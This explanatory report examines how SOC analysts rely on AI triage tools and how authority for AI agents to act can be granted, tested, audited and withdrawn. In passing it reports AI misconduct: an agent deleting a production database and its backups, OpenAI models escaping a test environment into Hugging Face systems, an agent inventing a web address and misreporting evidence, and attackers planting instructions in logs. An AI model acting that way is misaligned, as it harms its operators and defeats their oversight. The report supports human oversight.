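The study logged 144 steps on hiring, financial and legal tasks, but none on security. The participant's trust (H) did not change after 16 of 25 faults, and a warning without new instructions left it unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between H and M in all six cases of over-trust, but a correction raises M by design. H rose in three of those six cases, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the participant became more cautious.

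A SOC could avoid the problem of scales by asking analysts a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of the next 100 phishing alerts the tool will label correctly. If an analyst says 95 and the tool gets 80 right, the analyst over-trusts it by 15 alerts. Even an analyst who correctly answers 80 may not know which 20 labels are wrong, so the SOC would still have to count how often analysts follow and overrule the tool when it is right and when it is wrong.

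### What analysts ask language models

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a single security company sent to GPT-4 over 10 months, or about seven per analyst per month. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands, 22% were about writing or editing text, and 41% of interactions were one-off conversations. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of requests were for a direct answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves.

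This is observed behaviour, so it is better evidence than a survey of intentions. However, a record of queries doesn't include the analysts' final decisions or any check on whether the answers were right. An explanation can also settle a decision. If an analyst asks what a command does and the model wrongly describes it as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert without asking for a verdict. The 4% is therefore weak evidence that analysts did not over-rely on the model. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up that will compare two years of logs with analysts' accounts of their experience.

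### Six analysts and 108 tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) recorded analysts' final decisions. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and built the Companion, a language-model agent that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

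Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. Measuring reliance by how much text they reused would therefore have exaggerated how far they accepted the Companion's judgement. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all the verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
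|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. They often had information that the Companion lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 alerts that analysts changed from uncertain to benign came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which connect a private computer to the internet. Students at the university often set these up, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided that information. An attacker's tunnel could trigger the same rule, though, so closing these alerts out of habit carries some risk.

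Of the seven outright conflicts, Banstola and colleagues regard one as a clear error by the Companion. The alert linked to a malware sample as background, and the Companion reported the sample as if someone had found it on the machine. They consider the other six judgement calls.

The 38 benign verdicts matter more for safety, because the analysts agreed with every one. If any of those alerts came from a real attack, the Companion and the analyst both missed it, and nobody independently rechecked the tickets. The study provides good evidence that these analysts would overrule a verdict that seemed too alarming, but it can't show whether they would overrule a benign verdict that was wrong, which is usually the more harmful mistake.

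Banstola and colleagues suggest that their observations ease the concern that analysts will over-trust AI. They mention an analyst who caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. But we can't tell from one caught fabrication how many others analysts missed. They propose hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets, which would help estimate that number, especially if the sample included many benign verdicts.

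Analysts hardly used the Companion until it attached screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Before that, they wouldn't accept the same results as text, even when they were correct, because they couldn't tell whether the model had made them up. After this change and others, they used the Companion on 48% of tickets in the last four weeks. A screenshot is good evidence that a lookup took place and of what it returned, but it doesn't show that the result is relevant. In the malware error, the Companion looked up the sample it had wrongly connected to the machine, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine.

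Analysts also kept more of the text when the Companion followed instructions they had written themselves. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98% with these instructions and 70% with the original ones. Banstola and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. However, a revised set of instructions that changed only the report's layout had a median of 94%, so much of the difference may be due to formatting. The comparison is also between different analysts at different times.

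The interviews and the measurements didn't always match. One analyst said the Companion saved 10 minutes per ticket, but that analyst's median time with it was 20.6 minutes. An earlier estimate for tickets handled by hand was 8 minutes for a routine one and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The saving could still be real, because the measured times included interruptions and the analyst may have chosen harder tickets.

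*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes similar fieldwork by another team, which spent six months in a multinational company's SOC with 18 participants. Analysts there disliked a tool for writing log searches when it relied mostly on the vendor's examples, and used it more after the team added examples from the analysts' own work. Greater use is a good sign that the tool became more convenient or more accurate, but it doesn't measure whether analysts noticed its mistakes.

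### Automation bias and loss of practice

Automation bias can lead an analyst to accept a wrong label despite contrary evidence, or to overlook an attack because the tool didn't flag it. But following a wrong label is not always a sign of bias, since a careful analyst might have made the same mistake alone if the logs looked benign. Researchers can measure the label's effect by giving the same alerts to similar analysts without the tool's advice. If 30% of them get an alert wrong unaided and 75% get it wrong after seeing a wrong label, the label accounts for the extra 45 percentage points.

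The fieldwork in the two SOCs made no such comparison. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups, one with a language model and one without. They report that the group with the model made more accurate and consistent routine decisions, but warn that language models can weaken independent reasoning and make people's decisions more alike. Because there was only one group of each kind, differences between the participants could explain the results.

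Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. The researchers presented five risks of language models, and participants rated over-reliance highest in almost all interviews. The five risks did not include attacks on the models themselves, which many participants brought up anyway. Participants attributed over-reliance mostly to human factors such as inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision.

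One manager described how people could find that the model works well, skip a review because it is easier, and then skip more until the model is making decisions without anyone having decided that it should. Each skipped check may be reasonable on its own. If a tool is right 99% of the time and a check takes ten minutes, an analyst finds about one error per 17 hours of checking. The analyst notices the time saved immediately but may never hear about a missed attack. A SOC can counter this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and recording whether the analyst catches it.

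These interviews are evidence of what practitioners believe, and only indirectly of what they do. Most participants described human checks as standard practice, but a few admitted that they don't always verify the output. These admissions are believable because they are unflattering, but they can't show how common it is to skip verification.

There is even less evidence on whether analysts lose skill through lack of practice. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that the skill could fade as map reading has, until a SOC could no longer function without language models, but they classify this as something the analyst anticipated and had not experienced. In the university SOC, one analyst said near the end of the trial, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This shows that a habit can form quickly, but the same analyst also said that the time saved allowed deeper analysis. To detect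 a loss of skill, a SOC could have analysts handle a random share of alerts unaided and track their accuracy over several years.

Junior analysts may be most at risk of following the system when it is wrong. Some participants said that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors, although others thought the models were most useful to junior staff. If people become experts partly by doing routine triage, automating triage could also leave fewer experts in the future to check the system's work.

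### Why explanations can raise agreement without improving decisions

An explanation helps an analyst decide whether to follow an output only if it tends to be less convincing when the output is wrong. Suppose the tool that gets 80 of 100 labels right starts giving fluent explanations for all 100, and the analyst now follows 79 of the correct labels and 18 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 91% to 97%, but accuracy stays at 81% and the share of errors caught falls from 25% to 10%. Someone who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped.

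Language models are especially likely to cause this problem because they can write a plausible argument for almost any conclusion. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model's reasoning can look sound even when its answer is wrong. Yet many other participants wanted reasons and sources so they could check the output. Both views can be right, because analysts can test a claim by following a link to the original log, while a written argument may only make the claim more persuasive.

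Analysts may also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports that professionals consider whether a decision would withstand scrutiny from regulators, lawyers or auditors. A good written justification could make following a recommendation safer for an analyst's career without making the recommendation more likely to be right.

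Hahn and colleagues cite research by Nyre-Yu and colleagues on an explanation tool in real use. Analysts seldom used the tool, and their accuracy didn't improve. Because they used it so little, this is stronger evidence that the tool didn't suit their work than that explanations in general fail.

Designers also display confidence scores in the hope that people will rely on the tool more when its confidence is high and less when it is low. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this idea in a user study, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. Confidence scores are useful when they separate good outputs from bad ones. Suppose the tool reports 90% confidence in 60 of the 100 labels and 65% in the other 40, and both figures are accurate. The 40 less certain labels then contain 14 of the 20 errors, so the analyst knows which labels to check first. A constant 80% would be just as well calibrated, but it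 wouldn't help the analyst find the errors and might only encourage them to accept every label. Chowdhury and Tanvir used simulated analysts, so their work can't show how real ones would respond.

### An experiment without numbers

Malamas and Koutras (2026) address this question in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*. They describe a simulated SOC in which participants, not all of them professional analysts, used an AI tool to triage a sequence of clear, borderline and misleading alerts. They say they logged decisions, response times and overrides, and asked participants to explain their reasoning.

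They report that participants were more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than hedged ones. People accepted outputs more automatically when the tool frequently gave high-confidence recommendations, and deliberated more when its confidence varied. Participants who saw errors early tended to stay sceptical even after the tool improved.

These findings are plausible, but the paper does not give enough data to support them. It describes the study as a real experiment, but its account of the method and results includes no number of participants, statistical tests or effect sizes, and no acceptance or override rates in the text. One graph shows what Malamas and Koutras call a representative trend, but the paper does not state how many people the graph represents.

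The design also conflicts with the main comparison. Malamas and Koutras say that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, either everyone met an early error or nobody did, and it is unclear how they could compare people who had with people who had not. They may have meant people who noticed the early errors, but those people are probably more careful to begin with and would override the tool more often even without early errors.

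The shared sequence also makes the effect of wording hard to measure. If everyone saw assertive wording on the same alerts, those alerts may have been easier. A convincing test would show each alert with assertive wording to a random half of the participants and with hedged wording to the rest, then report how often each group followed correct and incorrect recommendations. Until someone publishes such results, the effect of wording on analysts is a reasonable hypothesis and should not determine how a SOC designs its tools.

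Thurner and colleagues propose a broader experiment that would compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while varying the model's reasoning, sources and confidence. The experiment would also measure how much the model's advice changes analysts' decisions.

### Is trust the right target?

Benk and Sokol, who think researchers overuse the idea of calibrated trust, point out that accepting an AI's recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. Drawing on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), they list others, such as following a fixed rule or taking small steps. For example, if an agent recommends isolating a server, an analyst might take a smaller step by blocking one suspicious connection and watching what happens. This may be the best decision, but an experiment that records only acceptance or rejection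 would count it as an override.

In Benk and Sokol's terms, trust calibration requires a small-world problem, where the options and possible outcomes are known. In a large-world problem, even the goals may be unclear, and the AI may change what the person wants to achieve, which also changes the standard for judging its advice. They propose that AI also help people choose a strategy and work out what the problem is.

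The best reply to Benk and Sokol comes from work they discuss themselves. Guo and colleagues (2024) define good reliance using statistical decision theory, which requires researchers to state the value of each outcome and compare people with the best possible decision-maker. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that an experiment without a defined decision problem can describe people's behavior but can't rigorously establish that they performed badly. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach works only when someone has already defined the problem.

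Benk and Sokol are right that a precise formula can't tell an analyst which goals to pursue. But judging the process instead of the outcome also requires a standard, and a SOC would want to know whether analysts with a better process stop more attacks. They concede that it is difficult to evaluate decisions without relying on outcomes.

Many disputes in triage can also become small-world problems once a SOC defines its terms. In four of the six judgement calls at the university, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the Companion called the alerts malicious while the analysts closed them as benign. If the SOC decides in advance whether a blocked attempt needs escalation, it can say which action was right even if it never learns who sent the traffic. It could then count how often analysts follow correct recommendations and overrule wrong ones.

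The right containment decision during an intrusion is harder to define in advance. When a SOC reviews the decision afterwards, it should ask what the analyst knew at the time and whether a smaller, reversible action was available. Those questions would matter much more than whether the analyst agreed with the AI.

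## How should authority to act be granted, limited and withdrawn?

A SOC has little time during an intrusion to debate whether software may disconnect a server, so it has to decide beforehand which actions an AI system may take alone, which need a person's approval, and what would make the SOC withdraw a permission.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, modelled on a standard for self-driving vehicles.

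| Level | Division of work | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Analysts do everything | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address by hand |
| 1, decision support | The system advises and analysts decide | The SIEM scores alerts by severity, and an analyst approves a suggested password reset |
| 2, semi-autonomous | The system prepares a response and analysts approve critical actions | Software starts isolating an infected machine, but waits for confirmation if it is a critical server |
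| 3, conditionally autonomous | The system acts, and analysts supervise and handle exceptions | Software removes phishing emails from mailboxes and blocks malicious addresses |
| 4, fully autonomous | The system runs the whole process and analysts audit it | Software contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models |

The example for level 2 mixes two levels. The software needs confirmation to isolate a critical server but apparently not an ordinary laptop, so it is at level 2 for critical servers and level 3 for laptops. A single level for the whole system would hide this difference. Mohsin and colleagues avoid this problem elsewhere by rating each task separately.

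A SOC can go further and grant authority for one action on one type of alert, because the harm from a mistake depends on the action and the system's record varies by type of alert. A grant might read: "When the ransomware detector fires on an office laptop, the system may isolate that laptop for two hours." This grant does not let the system isolate a server or act on a phishing alert, however well it does with laptops.

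Closing an alert needs its own grant of authority. In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells investigation agents, describes agents that collect evidence but have no privileges to change anything. Such an agent can't disconnect a machine by mistake, but its reports can still cause a missed attack if the SOC relies on them to close alerts.

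Narrow grants take more work. A SOC with 20 types of alert and five possible actions would have 100 grants to consider, each with its own evidence. It can combine alert types where mistakes do similar harm and the system performs equally well, and leave rare types to analysts.

### Four stages

The Australian government's cybersecurity agency and five partner agencies recommend starting with little autonomy and expanding it in phases. Their guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to roll it back. It sets no numerical conditions for either. For a grant to close phishing alerts, a SOC might use these:

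| Stage | What the system does | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records verdicts that analysts can't see | It has caught 29 attacks in a row | (first stage) |
| Recommendation | Shows its verdict before the analyst decides | Analysts overrule most of the wrong verdicts that testers plant | Its catch rate falls below 90% |
| Action after approval | Prepares the closure and waits for an analyst | It has caught 299 attacks in a row | Analysts approve most of the planted mistakes |
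| Action with review | Closes the alert, and analysts audit a sample | (last stage) | It misses more than six of 300 attacks, its model changes or a log source fails |

In silent running, analysts work as before, so the system's verdicts can't influence the decisions that the SOC compares them with. Mohsin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a malware detector only monitors until the SOC has confirmed its accuracy. If the system and the analyst disagree, a second analyst can investigate. The SOC should also recheck a sample of alerts that both would have closed, because the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that the system and the analysts share.

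The recommendation stage tests the analysts as well as the system. If they follow nearly every wrong verdict, moving to the approval stage would add delay but very little protection. The SOC could improve the evidence it shows analysts, or hide the system's verdicts from them and use those verdicts only to choose which alerts get a second look.

Some vendors suggest a period of time instead. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. A SOC that faces ten attacks a day would see 900 to 1,800 in that time. One that faces an attack a week would see 13 to 26. Catching all 13 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system misses fewer than 21% of attacks, and catching all 26 would lower that limit to 11%. The decision to give a system more authority should therefore depend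 on how many attacks it has seen, not how long it has been running.

### How many attacks a grant needs

Suppose a SOC wants to show that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system with a miss rate of 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

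The system has to catch 299 attacks without a miss. A useful shortcut is that n successes in a row rule out a miss rate above roughly 3/n. If the SOC wants to allow for a mistake, it must plan a longer test from the start:

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, it takes about 300,000 alerts to collect 299 attacks. The SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would receive that many alerts in a month, while the supercomputing centre would need about 170 years.

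Good systems often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 attacks, so a failed test doesn't show that a system is bad. The same system would pass the 628-attack test about 39% of the time. A SOC can reliably recognise a good system only if the test is much larger or the system's miss rate is well below the limit.

The attacks also have to be separate from one another. A system that recognised the run of login attempts in the database intrusion would have caught over a thousand attack alerts but shown only that it can detect one attack.

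Pooling different kinds of attack can hide a weakness. If a system catches all 299 attacks, of which 284 are phishing and 15 involve stolen passwords, its pooled record meets the 1% requirement. But catching 15 stolen-password attacks only rules out a miss rate above 18% for that kind of attack. This is another reason to grant authority by type of alert, although each type then has to be tested on 299 attacks of its own.

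The strictness of the requirement should depend on what would happen without the system. A Dropzone AI survey reported by ITPro found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. The vendor has an interest in making the problem look large, but any alert that nobody reads is in effect closed. A system that investigates those alerts can catch additional attacks even if it misses one in ten, as long as the SOC doesn't also use it to replace reviews that analysts already do well.

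### Auditing the alerts that nobody reads

Once a system closes alerts on its own, its misses usually stay hidden unless someone reopens those alerts. Without audits, a system that got worse at catching attacks could appear to be improving, because it would send analysts less work.

A random audit is simple but easy to misread. If analysts recheck 299 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of closed alerts are attacks. That assurance is nearly worthless in the running example, where attacks make up only 0.1% of all alerts, because a program that closed every alert would pass the same audit 74% of the time.

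The 1% limit on missed attacks is much stricter. With ten attacks a day, it permits one miss every ten days, or about one per 100,000 closed alerts. To confirm this from random audits alone, analysts would have to recheck about 300,000 closed alerts and find no missed attacks. At one minute each, that would take 5,000 hours.

Analysts can find missed attacks sooner by concentrating their audits on the closed alerts most likely to contain them. Suppose the system closes 9,891 alerts a day, one of which is a missed attack, and half of its misses are among the 500 closed alerts with the highest scores. A random audit of 100 alerts a day would find a miss about every 99 days. If analysts instead checked 80 of the top 500 and 20 of the rest, they would find one about every 12 days. Alerts whose investigations found no records would also be good ones to check.

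The 20 random checks are still necessary because only they can find an attack the system was confident about. To estimate the total number of misses, the SOC has to weight each miss it finds by how rarely it samples the group the miss came from. A miss among the top 500 stands for about 6 (500/80), and a miss among the rest stands for about 470 (9,391/20). Because a single miss among the rest would greatly increase the estimate, the SOC should investigate it more closely before anyone relies on the total.

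The auditor should not see the system's verdict or its written explanation until after deciding. Otherwise their agreement proves little, as with the benign verdicts in the university SOC. Analysts can also work backwards from confirmed attacks, searching the closed alerts for earlier signs of each intrusion. This takes little work and finds alerts that were closed by mistake during real attacks.

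### When an old record stops counting

A record applies only to one version of a system under one set of conditions. If the vendor replaces the model, the 299 attacks are evidence only about the old model. A new prompt, a new tool or a lost log source can change an agent's behaviour just as much. This is a particular problem at Level 4 in the table above, because the system invalidates its record each time it updates its own detection models.

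A SOC can recover some of the evidence by replaying stored alerts through the new version. If both versions catch the same 299 attacks, the update probably hasn't broken anything obvious. For an agent, the SOC must also preserve the logs that the agent would have searched. A replay can't show how the new version handles previously unseen attacks, and the result is weaker evidence if the vendor trained the new model on the same cases. The safest course is to return to silent running or approval until the new version has handled recent attacks, and to keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

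Drift in attackers' methods makes a record less relevant even when the system stays the same. A SOC with one attack a week needs nearly six years to see 299 attacks, and by then much of the evidence may describe methods that attackers have abandoned. It therefore can't show a miss rate below 1% from current real attacks, and has to use simulations or restrict the system to actions whose mistakes it can tolerate.

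The rule for withdrawing authority needs as much thought as the rule for granting it. Withdrawing it after any miss is too strict, because even a system with a steady miss rate of 1% has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 300 attacks. If the SOC runs 300 simulated attacks a month and withdraws authority when the system misses seven or more, it would wrongly withdraw it from that system in about 3% of months. If the miss rate rose to 5%, the SOC would withdraw it in more than 99% of months.

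Some events justify withdrawing authority immediately, without waiting for statistics. They include an action outside the grant, a missing entry in the system's log, and signs that an attacker has planted instructions in the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. It makes sense for software to withdraw authority in seconds and for people to decide when to restore it, because a mistaken withdrawal wastes some of the analysts' time, while leaving authority in place can let the same fault recur on every machine.

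### Limits that hold however good the record is

A system with an excellent record can still fail badly on its next case, so some limits shouldn't loosen as trust grows. The most basic limit is a set of permissions enforced by software outside the model. A model may misread an instruction such as "never delete a backup", or an attacker may override it, but neither can delete backups through an account that lacks permission to do so.

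IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a failure of this kind outside security. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. This is only one company's account, but the lesson about permissions doesn't depend on why the agent deleted the data.

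The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep acting on an out-of-date approval. They recommend checking each request as it arrives, issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Agents should also have no write access to logs, since a compromised agent could erase evidence of what it did.

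Before a SOC grants authority for an action, it should test that the action can be undone. Analysts can remove a block on an address in moments, but nobody can restore a deleted file without a backup. Even a reversible action can do permanent harm. For example, reconnecting a hospital's server doesn't undo harm caused during the two hours it was offline. Some SOCs may want a machine's isolation to expire automatically, which limits the damage from a false alarm but gives the attacker network access again if the alarm was real. It is better to alert an analyst at the deadline than to reconnect the machine automatically.

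A rate limit bounds the harm a bad system can do, but it doesn't make the system useful. The classifier in the running example flags 109 alerts a day, nine of which are attacks. If it may isolate only ten machines a day, a faulty update can't disconnect the whole company. But if it acts on flags in the order they arrive, on average fewer than one of those ten isolations will be for a real attack. An attacker could also use up the limit with decoys, so reaching it should alert a person.

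**Protected assets.** A SOC can list machines and accounts that the system may never touch without approval, such as the servers that manage everyone's logins, medical equipment and emergency administrator accounts. The list has to stay current, because it doesn't protect a new server until someone adds it. An attacker who learns what is on the list also knows where the software won't act on its own, so these assets need a person who can respond quickly at any hour.

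### When is human approval a real check?

An approval step protects an organisation only if the approver could realistically say no. The approver needs time to examine the case, evidence beyond the system's own summary, authority to refuse, and some alternative to doing nothing. If a system sends one analyst 100 requests in an eight-hour shift, and checking the evidence for each takes ten minutes, the analyst can properly check fewer than half of them.

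The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists oversight fatigue and over-reliance on AI output among the risks of using AI for security. Security teams can measure the problem here too by planting mistakes, provided that software blocks the action even if the analyst approves it. If analysts catch five of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 9% to 49%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to reject a claim that approval stops most mistakes.

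Designers and operators should decide which of the system's actions need approval, as the joint guidance specifies. The system should not make this decision itself, because an agent that overestimates its chance of success, like the coding agents described earlier, would tend to skip approval when it is needed.

Approval also takes time that an attacker can use. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes research by Elastic, a security vendor, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Part of that hour may be spent finding someone with the authority to decide. CISA, the US government's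 cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to name those people in advance, which would shorten the delay without giving software more authority.

American officials disagree about how much human involvement is realistic. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports an October 2026 discussion in which Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have the staff for this and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Rojas is probably right about actions that are frequent and easy to undo, because approving each one would use up attention that serious decisions need. Phogat's position is much stronger for shutting down a border system, because one wrong action could do more harm than a year of approvals would.

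For many alerts, a SOC can let the system take a small, temporary step while an analyst investigates. Bugal gives the example of preventing a user from opening additional sessions. This slows an attacker without interrupting the user's current work.

### How much authority SOCs grant now

The largest recent survey on this question comes from Strike48, a company that sells agents for security teams. It polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 74% had deployed agents in their SOC. Asked about authority:

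- 47% have people carry out the agents' actions or approve them beforehand
- 23% let agents act within defined boundaries
- 30% allow high or full autonomy

The 30% is hard to interpret without knowing which actions it covers. A team that lets an agent close duplicate alerts and a team that lets one disconnect servers could both report high autonomy. The respondents were leaders describing their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers against the permissions their agents had.

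According to the survey, deployment rose from 36% in May to 74%. Strike48's May survey, described in its *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), had only 100 respondents, so some of the rise may come from asking different people. In the May survey, 84% agreed that agents should do the work of junior analysts, but only 22% were ready to automate it.

When asked what they would require before trusting an agent to act alone, 57% of the 534 leaders chose proven accuracy in their own environment over time, and 53% chose a full audit trail. Fewer chose technical enforcement of limits (46%), a precisely defined scope (44%) or reliable rollback (40%). This order may be wrong for a SOC that sees few attacks, which could need years to prove an agent's accuracy but can enforce limits and test rollback this month.

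Strike48 also found that distrust was highest among teams using agents for only one purpose. Its president, Tim Leehealy, attributes this to teams giving a single agent one long prompt and expecting it to do an analyst's whole job. Distrust could just as plausibly be the cause, since teams that had a bad experience with their first agent would be unlikely to deploy a second.

### Official guidance and the law

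On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK under which organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this leaves very little room for agents in a SOC, because security logs are sensitive and containment is seldom low-risk.

The Australian agency's separate guidance on cyber defence is more permissive. It allows autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and describes AI running several response playbooks at once while people keep control of high-impact decisions. It also tells buyers to test tools in their own environment, because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. The two documents are easiest to reconcile if risk is treated as a property of the action, so that blocking one outside address for an hour could qualify as low-risk even when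 the agent doing it works in a sensitive environment.

In July, after OpenAI models left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. It also called for ways to interrupt or halt an agent. None of these three documents specifies how many attacks a system must catch before it may act alone, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* is still a draft, so for now each SOC has to set that number itself.

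The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, so an alert-triage tool at a power company would probably fall outside this category. A product that also monitors the plant for dangerous faults would have a weaker claim to the exclusion. The exclusion doesn't extend to the Act's other high-risk categories, so the triage tool could still count as high-risk under the rules on employment if an employer used it to evaluate how staff behave at work.
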